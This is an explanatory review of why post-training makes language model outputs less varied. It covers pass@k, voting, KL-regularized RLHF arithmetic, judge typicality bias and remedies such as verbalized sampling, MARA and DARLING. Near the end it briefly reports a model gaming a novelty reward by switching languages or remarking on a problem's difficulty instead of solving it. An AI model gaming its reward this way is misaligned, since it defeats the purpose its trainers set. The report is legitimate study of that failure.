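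Pass@k can also miss a loss of variety among correct answers, because for a given *k* it depends only on *p*. A model that always solves a problem by the same method gets the same score as one that alternates between five methods, if both are right equally often. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of its own shortest correct answers. The two versions had nearly the same pass@32 (96.9% and 97.2%), but the correct solutions from reinforcement learning were 15% less varied in wording. The gap was still 14% when the team cut the solutions to equal length.

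### Why voting stops helping

Majority voting works when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A single attempt will probably fail, but a vote over many attempts will almost certainly pick the right answer. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer the other 70% of the time, the vote will almost certainly be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* gives an early example of the benefit, in which voting over 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

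Voting raised the accuracy of Olmo's base model by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the Think model's nearly identical correct answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because voting compares only the final numbers, and correct solutions all give the same number, however they reach it. The Think model also had at most four points left to gain, since its first attempts succeeded 93% of the time and its pass@16 was no higher than 97%.

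Their comparison of two models with equal accuracy is better evidence. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero version both got about 49% right on the first attempt. Voting added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were twice as varied. RL-Zero's wrong answers were probably more varied too, and voting depends on that variety.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured wrong answers directly, drawing 74,944 answers from the same models with a reasoning mode switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions without a fixed list of options, the models gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off. The experiment changed how the models answered, not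 their training, but matching errors harm a vote in the same way whatever causes them.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting is worse than asking once, because a single attempt may still be right. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small tuned models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 answers lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because the gains on the other questions outweighed these losses.

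On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions with a tempting wrong answer, voting lowered the Olmo base model's score by 1.4 points, the Think model's by 1.7 and the Instruct model's by 0.1. These figures from Karouzos and colleagues give little support to their claim that the loss of variety amplifies such errors. The fall in pass@16, from 28.5% for the base model to about 19% for the tuned models, is more serious, because it means the tuned models no longer produced some correct answers that the base model had found within 16 attempts. All the scores are low enough to suggest strict marking, so some of this fall may reflect how the tuned models phrased their answers.

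### Better stories, and more alike

Stories have no single correct answer, so Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the lost variety was errors and how much was good answers. They could, however, measure wording, meaning and quality separately. Variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to about 0.80 in both tuned models, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By the Vendi score, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, and 16 from either tuned model were equivalent to 2.6.

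The rise in variety of wording may partly reflect less repetition within each of the tuned models' stories, because the measure pools all 16 texts and counts repetition both within and between them. The fall in variety of meaning is harder to explain away, and it fits what Hamilton and Mimno found when they counted lighthouse keepers.

GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, picked the tuned models' stories over the base model's about 97% of the time. RL-Zero versions kept all of the base model's variety and won only about half of their comparisons. Much of the base model's variety was therefore probably among poor stories. But the judge compared one pair of stories at a time, so its choices could reflect better writing but not how closely a tuned model's next 15 stories would resemble the first.

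The loss was larger on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values. Both tuned models kept only 22% of the base model's variety there. Pooling could explain part of this loss, since answers that all present both sides would have similar embeddings. The team says its measures can't show which perspectives a model has lost.

### Counting only the usable answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a score that combines variety with quality. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that describe an input but not what to compute from it. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they give the same outputs, even if their code differs. In its simplest form, the score is the number of different valid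 programs divided by the number of attempts.

An example with invented figures shows how this can reverse the usual result. A base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run, and all 8 do different things. Its score is 8/32, or 25%. A tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 run, but those 28 do only 16 different things. Its score is 16/32, or 50%, even though only its working programs include repeats.

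The team tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at two sizes each. Tuned models scored higher than base models, and models that had gone through reinforcement learning scored well above those with only SFT. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models did. Tuning made the valid programs less varied, but the increase in their number outweighed that loss.

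The scoring method weakens the first result. For most comparisons, the team used a version of the score based on pairs of programs, and the paper's formula counts a working program and a broken one as different. If the team applied the formula as printed, a model could raise its score by going from almost no working programs to about half, even if all the working ones did the same thing. The comparison among valid programs doesn't have this problem.

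For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. Each pair's score was its dissimilarity multiplied by both quality ratings. Two stories with quality 0.5 and dissimilarity 0.9 would score 0.23, while two with quality 0.9 and dissimilarity 0.5 would score 0.41. Tuned models scored higher on this measure too, even though their stories were much more alike. The ranking therefore depends on how much quality a reader would give up for more varied stories.

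Whether a tuned or a base model gives more variety may also depend on how many answers someone generates. Shypula and colleagues generated 32 per prompt, and at that number the tuned models' higher success rate more than made up for their duplicates. With many more attempts, a tuned model might run out of new programs sooner, so a researcher who can discard thousands of failures automatically might still get more different programs from a base model.

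## Why does the same training make output uniform?

Removing errors explains only part of the uniformity, so post-training must also make some good answers rarer. Researchers have looked for the cause in the objective that RLHF maximises, the judges' tastes, the example answers that models imitate and the base model.

### An early dispute over OpenAI's models

In 2022, users found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a tuned relative of GPT-3, strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on answers that people had rated highly, which is closer to supervised fine-tuning, and hadn't used RLHF. Before this emerged, many users blamed RLHF because reinforcement learning was known to concentrate on a few rewarded outcomes.

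In 2023, researchers repeated the test with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Its answers didn't converge on 97, and on another random-number prompt the base model's answers varied the least of the three models. The researchers found no consistent pattern across four prompts. They suggested that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, had kept the RLHF model close to its starting point.

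Critics objected that the test measured only how evenly each model spread its probability over the next token. A model can vary its wording and still end every story the same way. OpenAI researchers saw this when they once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended at a wedding party whatever opening they gave it. Some users who wrote poetry with both tuned models also found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive than text-davinci-002.

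Both sides were partly right, because supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's output without any reward, and a reward can narrow it in ways that a test on random numbers misses. OpenAI published too little about how it trained these models for outsiders to investigate further. Most of the better evidence comes from open models, which researchers can test after each stage of training.

### How a small gap in reward becomes a large gap in probability

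GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that RLHF would narrow a model's output even if the training worked perfectly. They start from the formula for the RLHF optimum, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(*r*/β). Dividing the result for answer A by the result for answer B removes the term *Z*, which is the same for both:

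π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and A scores 0.1 points more than B. With β = 0.05, the last factor is exp(2), or 7.39, and the split goes from 50:50 to 88:12. Yet by the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that judges would choose A over B only 52.5% of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with β = 0.001, which they describe as common. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model that picks the wrong answer in about three out of ten comparisons can't reliably measure a gap that small, so which of two good jokes the trained model produces may be close to arbitrary.

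The starting probabilities matter too. In one simulation, two good answers scored 0.75 and 1, and the lower-scoring one started out about 6.7 times as likely. The two are equally likely at the optimum only if β is about 0.13. The lower-scoring answer remains more likely above that value, and the higher-scoring one becomes more likely below it, so adjusting β mostly changes which answer dominates.

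The training objective doesn't reward variety for its own sake. The reward model scores each answer alone, and a labeller who likes a joke can't mark it down for having been given to thousands of other users. Of 1,008 jokes that researchers collected from ChatGPT in 2023, more than 90% were repeats of the same 25. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that, without a KL penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on one text if that text has the highest reward. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

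*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that the optimum gives a probability above zero to every answer that had one in the starting model. But a user will never see an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³, and the proof does not establish how much variety remains at a given β.

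Experimental results are harder for GX-Chen and colleagues to explain. If the formula described real training, a stronger penalty should restore the starting model's variety, but in Kirk and colleagues' tests it reduced variety further. Training in those tests probably stopped well short of the optimum, in which case the formula describes the model that training was moving toward rather than the one it produced.

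### How a majority's taste can take over

The same arithmetic applies when people disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a tuned model almost completely ignores what a minority prefers. The table shows how often a model at the optimum would give answer A if it initially gave A and B equally often.

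| β | 52.5% of judges prefer A | 73% of judges prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 0.05 | 88% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the model gives each answer as often as judges prefer it. At any lower value, it gives the majority's answer more often than that, and at β = 0.1 it almost never gives the answer that 27% of people prefer. The match at β = 1 also depends on the starting model giving both answers equally often. If the starting model had given B nine times as often as A, it would still give B 77% of the time after training, although most judges prefer A.

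Whether this is a fault depends on the question. If a model has good reason to think that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it shouldn't answer Sydney as often as labellers believe it. But if 27% of labellers prefer a different poem or dinner recipe, that is a large share of people to ignore. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases, because the labellers split 73:27 in both.

### When good answers earn the same reward

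Automatic checks give every correct answer a reward of 1, which removes small reward gaps between correct answers. As in the three-answer example, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers then stays the same, whatever the value of β. Training can't make a rare correct method more likely relative to a common one, but it shouldn't make it relatively less likely either.

In practice, this training often does make output uniform. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both numbers equally when they were in the right format. They tried several values of β and repeated the training with different random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The optimum never favours the answer that began as less likely, so it cannot explain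 any run that settled on 2.

Training probably makes output uniform partly because of how it samples answers. Suppose a model gives a plain true answer 45% of the time, a lively true answer 30% of the time and a false answer 25% of the time, and each true answer earns a reward of 1 while the false one earns 0. Each time a true answer comes up, training makes it a little more likely, so the plain answer gains faster and then comes up even more often. Once the model has stopped giving the false answer, all rewards are equal, and only the KL penalty can restore the old ratio between the two true answers. If the penalty is weak or absent, as it was for Olmo 3, the imbalance stays. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have seen models drop equally good solutions in many uses of reinforcement learning, including outside language.

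*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds another reason, the limits of the network. The ideal result of pass-or-fail training is the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out and everything else in proportion. A real network can't filter that precisely, so training selects among imperfect models. In an invented example, one reachable model keeps most of the variety, is right 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model. Another repeats a few safe answers, is right 99% of the time and has a divergence of 4. At β = 0.05, the varied model scores 0.90 on the full objective (accuracy minus β times the divergence) and the repetitive one scores 0.79. At β = 0.001, the repetitive one scores higher, 0.986 to 0.949. The paper presents this shift as a qualitative prediction from the mathematics.

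The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but they may not be a real counterexample. Their accuracy on school mathematics also hardly changed, so the training may have altered them too little for any narrowing to appear.

### Judges who prefer familiar text

None of this explains why the answer that survives training often seems stale. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the labellers who judge the answers. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better. If labellers share this typicality bias, they will choose the more familiar of two equally good answers.

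Zhang and colleagues add the bias to the reward as a separate term. They use the base model's own probability as a measure of how typical a text is, since pretraining teaches the model what text usually looks like. The reward becomes

*r*(*x*,*y*) = *r*_true(*x*,*y*) + α · log π_ref(*y*|*x*)

where *r*_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (There is also a noise term, which doesn't affect the result.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum brings in a factor of exp(α · log π_ref/β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combined with the π_ref already in the formula, this gives

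π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_ref(*y*|*x*)^(1 + α/β) · exp(*r*_true(*x*,*y*)/β)

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that training builds the change into the model. In the three-answer example, the plain and lively true answers are equally good and start at a ratio of 60:40. If α/β is 4, training raises that ratio to the fifth power, and it becomes 88:12. The lively answer loses share only because it was less common at the start.

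The bias can also reduce accuracy when the familiar answer is a misconception. If the starting probabilities in the example are swapped, so that the false answer has 45% and the plain true one 25%, training cuts the false answer to 1.5% without the bias but only to 9% with it.

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

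That is good evidence of a modest preference for typical text. It is less clear whether the preference is a bias, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clumsy or rambling answer can be correct, but it will also be less probable under a base model, so the estimate may partly reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing.

The estimated α also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total log-probability of the answer. For answers of equal length, α must first be divided by the number of tokens. With β = 0.05, using 0.57 without this conversion turns a 60:40 ratio into more than 99:1. With the conversion, the ratio becomes about 65:35 for a joke of 20 tokens and 61:39 for an answer of 200. For long answers, the effect becomes large again only at a much lower β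 (83:17 at β = 0.001). The formula shows how the bias could cause mode collapse, but the measured α doesn't establish that the bias is strong enough to cause most of it.

Some of the best-known habits of tuned models don't look like typical human writing. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", three sample answers all described a woman named Elara vanishing and her side of the bed being cold. Hamilton and Mimno found that the name almost never appears in published novels, so a judge who liked familiar names would favour Sarah or Emma instead.

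Labellers may have other tastes that narrow a model's output. Users of the early ChatGPT noticed that its poems were almost all in rhymed four-line stanzas, even when they asked for free verse. One explanation they offered was that labellers may have rewarded rhyme because anyone can check for it, while few people feel able to judge a poem without it. Nobody outside OpenAI could test this, but such a preference would narrow the output in the same way as a taste for the familiar.

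Zhang and colleagues had Tülu 3 70B continue poems after each stage of training, and scored the continuations for variety of meaning from 0 to 100. The score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model was trained on any comparisons, which limits how much any preference can explain.

### Imitating a few sources

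In principle, supervised fine-tuning should make a model's output as varied as its examples, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. If 40% of the metaphors for time in the examples compare it to a river, the best-fitting model will do the same in 40% of its own metaphors for time.

Much of today's example data comes from other tuned models, whose output has already become less varied. That may be why the Think line of Olmo 3 lost so much variety when it imitated only two models. Imitation would also explain how the name Elara could spread between companies. A name that one popular model overuses ends up in the examples used to train the next model, and in web pages that later base models learn from.

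Repeated training on the same examples can also make output more uniform. Most data sets give one answer per prompt, and a model trained on them many times starts to memorise those answers. It then puts nearly all its probability on the memorised answer, even when the prompt has many good ones. InstructGPT was trained on its examples 16 times, which may have had this effect.

The chat format may also play a part. Post-training wraps every question and answer in the same fixed template of markers, and the model learns to associate a certain style with text inside it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yun and colleagues in which structured templates alone made models' output less varied. Fortier, Chen and West's own experiments show that a much smaller cue can have the same effect.

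### Did the base model already have a favourite?

Fortier and colleagues gave base models, which have not been tuned as assistants, the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and let them continue. The answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. Putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words was enough to make the models answer like assistants, with much less variety. Llama 3.1 8B called time a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 called it a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

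Fortier and colleagues conclude from this and other tests that models learn to favour certain answers in pretraining and that post-training only reveals and strengthens this tendency. They first measured how similar the answers were after each stage of post-training, using 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended prompts from Jiang and colleagues. The table gives the average similarity between answers to the same prompt.

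| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues interpret these figures as strong convergence after the first stage, which is fair for Olmo but less so for Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and Tülu's answers after supervised fine-tuning were hardly more alike than that. Most of the convergence that this measure can detect in Tülu happened during DPO. However, the prompts that drew the most uniform answers were nearly the same at every stage, which suggests that later training strengthens existing tendencies.

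In the next experiment, Fortier and colleagues changed the training data, fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected, so the 30 examples taught the model only what an answer should look like. The model still used some images more than others. On average, the most common image for each topic appeared in 39% of the model's metaphors on that topic.

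The team then added a single metaphor for each topic to the data. When it used the image the model already used most, such as a river for time, that image rose to 69% of answers on average. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached no more than 12% on any topic. When it used food ("Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon"), the model never picked it up, and still described time as a river in 48% of answers. In a further test on time alone, the model did start using the sandwich metaphor after the team put five to seven copies of the example into the data.

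Fortier and colleagues' experiment suggests that fine-tuning needs some repetition to introduce a new favourite but almost none to amplify an existing one. They conclude that it can't introduce one at all, which is too strong, because in their last result seven copies among roughly 1,000 examples were enough. That is less than 1% of the data, and a developer who takes millions of examples from one or two models will include that many repeats of those models' pet phrases without noticing.

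The tests on base models also have a weakness, because all three models are recent enough for their pretraining text to include plenty of chatbot output. "Sure! Happy to help." may work because the model was trained on thousands of pages in which those words precede a tuned model's answer. If so, the base model is imitating post-trained ones. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to converge. A base model trained only on text from before 2022 would allow a cleaner test.

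The surrounding text also had a large effect. When three well-worn metaphors came before the request, Llama's base model compared time to a river or a thief in 99% of cases. After three less conventional metaphors, that fell to 29%, and no other image became dominant. So the base model has no fixed default image, and an assistant's opening line may make answers more uniform partly because it signals that something conventional should follow.

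How often an idea occurs in pretraining text doesn't settle which one wins. Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary check that frequency alone couldn't predict their models' favourites. An example from Zhang and colleagues points the same way. Asked to name a US state, a tuned model said California about 95% of the time, although New York was the most common in the sample of pretraining text they used for comparison. (Some of those mentions may well mean the city.)

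### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible, because their effects multiply. Suppose a base model picks a river over a candle 55% of the time, and the example answers raise that to 60%. A typicality bias with α/β = 4 then raises it to 88%. If the reward model also scores the river 0.1 points higher, then at β = 0.05 the figure reaches 98%. No step looks alarming on its own, and a researcher who studied any one of them would find a real cause.

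The effect of judges' typicality bias depends on the training objective more than Zhang and colleagues allow. In their formula, the strength of the bias (α) appears only divided by the weight of the KL penalty (β). The same biased judges would therefore reduce variety only a little if the penalty were strong, but even a slight bias would reduce it a lot if the penalty were weak. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call typicality bias a more fundamental cause than the algorithm, one that would remain even with a perfect reward model and perfect training.

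The view of Fortier and colleagues conflicts more directly with the evidence from Olmo 3. If example answers can only reveal what pretraining put in the model, more varied examples shouldn't help much, as they say. Yet Olmo 3 regained much of its lost variety when its examples came from more sources, though their format also changed. One difference is that Fortier and colleagues changed a handful of examples on five topics, while the Allen Institute replaced more than two million. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changes on that scale.

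Results also differ across studies on which stage removes the most variety. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of it from Tülu's poems and from Olmo's Think line, but when Li and colleagues had a larger Olmo model continue stories, most of the loss happened during DPO. The formulas allow for both results, because preference training can remove only the variety that remains after supervised fine-tuning. Little remains if the fine-tuning examples were narrow, but most of it does if they were broad.

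## Can variety be kept without bringing the errors back?

Developers and users can recover much of the lost variety without giving up accuracy, and in some tests the more varied model was also more accurate. Judging a remedy requires measuring both how much variety it adds and how much it reduces accuracy or quality, because variety alone is easy to get from an untuned base model.

### Why raising the temperature is a poor remedy

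A higher temperature makes rare answers more likely, whether or not they are true. Suppose a tuned model gives a plain true answer 88% of the time, a lively true one 11% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. If the software chose a whole answer in a single draw, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would change the shares to 68%, 24% and 7%. The lively answer would become about twice as common, but the false one would become about seven times as common, because the rarest answers increase by the largest factor.

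In a real answer, every token carries this risk. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a bad token from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance that a 200-token answer contains at least one rises from 18% to 63%.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had small models write stories at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, raising the temperature lowered quality, and beyond a certain point it didn't make the stories more varied.

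### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. The user asks the model for several answers in one message, each with a probability. A prompt might read: "Write five short stories about a bear, picked at random from all the ones you could write, and give the probability of each." To get less typical stories, the user can ask only for ones with a probability below 10%.

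Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model has a most likely response to every kind of request. Asked for one joke, it tends to give one particular joke. Asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it tends to give a range of jokes, which can be closer to what it learned in pretraining.

On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as asking for one answer at a time. With Tülu 3 70B after DPO, the variety score for poems rose from 10.8 to about 30, two-thirds of the base model's 45.4. Larger models gained more. Quality dropped somewhat, mainly in smaller models, and fell further as the number of answers per request increased.

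Much of the benefit comes from asking for several answers, whether or not the prompt also asks for probabilities. The team asked models 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state, and collected 100 answers per question.

| Request | Share of the possible correct answers found | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 10% | 100% |
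| A list | 64% | 96% |
| A list with probabilities | 67% | 96% |

People who compared pairs of jokes saw the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, jokes from a list 2.93 and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01. For stories, a plain list barely helped, scoring 2.76 against 2.74 for single requests, but adding probabilities raised the score to 3.06. The study covered only ten topics for each kind of writing.

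*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for every possible answer and found that verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Someone who wants a list of ideas therefore doesn't need to ask for probabilities. Probabilities are more useful for imitating a population, for example in a simulated survey. Those GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet gave for US states came close to how often each state appears in a large sample of web text, whereas a plain list gave every state equal weight.

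Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the extra variety brought back errors, using 300 factual questions from SimpleQA. When the models gave five answers with a probability for each, the answer with the highest probability was correct 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for a single direct answer. The difference is too small to count as an improvement, and one model, Qwen3-235B, did worse (38.1% against 41.6%). At least one of the five answers was correct for 44.8% of the questions, compared with 43.0% for five separate direct attempts. But a factual question usually has only one correct answer, so a user who reads five different answers will usually see at least four wrong ones.

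The team tested the safety of six models with 353 harmful requests. The models refused 98.2% of the requests when asked directly and 97.5% with verbalized sampling, a difference of about three requests per model.

### Giving rare good answers a larger reward

The remaining methods change the training. GX-Chen and colleagues, who showed how small gaps in reward become large gaps in probability, propose adjusting the rewards so that all good answers end up equally likely. They call the method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It adds a few steps after the program has scored a batch of answers:

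1. Set a threshold τ, and count an answer as good if its reward is at least τ.
2. Among the good answers, find the one to which the starting model gave the highest probability. Call this answer the anchor, *z*.
3. Leave the rewards of all answers below the threshold unchanged.
4. Replace the reward of each good answer *y* with *R*(*z*) + β · log(π_ref(*z*)/π_ref(*y*)), where *R*(*z*) is the anchor's original reward.

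Training then continues as usual. The rarer a good answer was at the start, the larger its bonus, and the bonus exactly cancels the low starting probability in the formula for the optimum:

π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*_new(*y*)/β) = π_ref(*z*) · exp(*R*(*z*)/β)

The right-hand side is the same for every good answer, so all of them get the same final probability.

In the earlier example, the plain true answer starts at 45%, the lively true one at 30% and the false one at 25%, with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 and β = 0.5. If the threshold is 0, the plain answer is the anchor. MARA then raises the lively answer's reward to 1 + 0.5 × ln(45/30), or 1.20, and leaves the false answer's at −1. Ordinary training would give the three answers final probabilities of 59.6%, 39.8% and 0.6%. MARA gives each true answer 49.7% and the false one 0.5%, so the lively answer is more likely than under ordinary training and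 the false one is no more likely.

This result depends on the reward model scoring the false answer below the threshold. If that answer scored above it, MARA would make all three answers equally common, and the false one would rise from 25% to 33%. MARA also ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so a low threshold would make mediocre answers as common as excellent ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on the task of producing 1 or 2 at random. Ordinary training had made all but one run settle on a single number, but with MARA, many runs produced both about equally often and still learned the required format. The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real chat prompts, and the results were less clear.

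| Training | Quality, by a second reward model | Distinct answers per prompt | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |

Quality went up, but the gain of 0.26 distinct answers over ordinary training is about as large as the margin of error (0.25). The embedding measure shows no gain. A variant that measures the KL penalty in the opposite direction reached 4.62 distinct answers, but still had no more variety of meaning than ordinary training. According to the GX-Chen and colleagues project page, MARA improves variety with no loss of quality, as their theory predicts. The number test supports this claim better than the chat test.

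*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of producing it. If two correct answers come up 80% and 20% of the time and each earns a reward of 1, their adjusted rewards are 1.25 and 5. Training then favours the rarer answer until the two are equally common. The KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only keeps the model close to its starting point.

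*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) suggests changing the penalty so that it measures the distance between the models differently. GX-Chen and colleagues tried one alternative, the reversed KL penalty, and found that it didn't prevent collapse without their change to the rewards.

### Rewarding answers that are both good and different

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that rewards an answer both for its quality and for differing from the model's other answers to the same prompt. DARLING samples eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human labels groups those that say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and DARLING multiplies this by the answer's quality score.

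Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which use the same pun on "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3. The other two jokes score 1. If the bug jokes have a quality of 0.9 and the others 0.7, multiplying quality by diversity gives a reward of 0.6 for each bug joke and 0.7 for each of the others. Nonsense with a quality of 0 gets a reward of 0, even if it is unusual.

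The team trained two Llama assistants on 10,000 chat prompts. The table shows how many distinct answers the assistants gave on NoveltyBench, which tests variety, and how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a comparison model's on AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None beyond the original assistant | 5.28 | 31.9% |
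| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None beyond the original assistant | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Part of DARLING's gain in quality comes from no longer dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a change that is separate from its new reward for variety. When Li and colleagues made only this change to ordinary training of the smaller model, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, which is more than half of DARLING's advantage. The number of distinct answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the gain in variety does come from the new reward.

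These tests measure whether a judge likes the answers, not whether they are true. In one example, a user asks for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Coach, and Bellroy twice, but each time it also gave the reasoning, with details about warranties and leather that someone would need to check.

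Mathematics gives a better test of accuracy. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on problems whose final answers a program could check. On four sets of competition problems, the model solved 26.9% at the first attempt, compared with 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It solved 61.0% at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.4%. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points on the first measure and 10.2 on the second. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration, since a model that tries different methods during training has more chances to find one that works.

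The result depends heavily on how "different" is defined. When the team rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, first-attempt accuracy in mathematics fell to 22.5%, lower than with ordinary training. The model had learned to earn the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

### Variety only when someone asks for it

Variety doesn't help a user who asks for Einstein's birthday, because the question has only one correct answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which trains one model to work in two modes. In the varied mode, the software adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" before the user's prompt. In the standard mode, it leaves the instruction out, and the model gives one ordinary answer.

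During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and a reward model scores the answers. An answer earns a bonus for variety only if its score passes a threshold for that prompt. To set the threshold, the team scores five answers from the original model, then takes the lowest score and adds a fixed fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. The bonus depends on the distance to the nearest of the other five roles' answers, so nearly identical answers earn little. Penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting block some easy ways to make answers look different.

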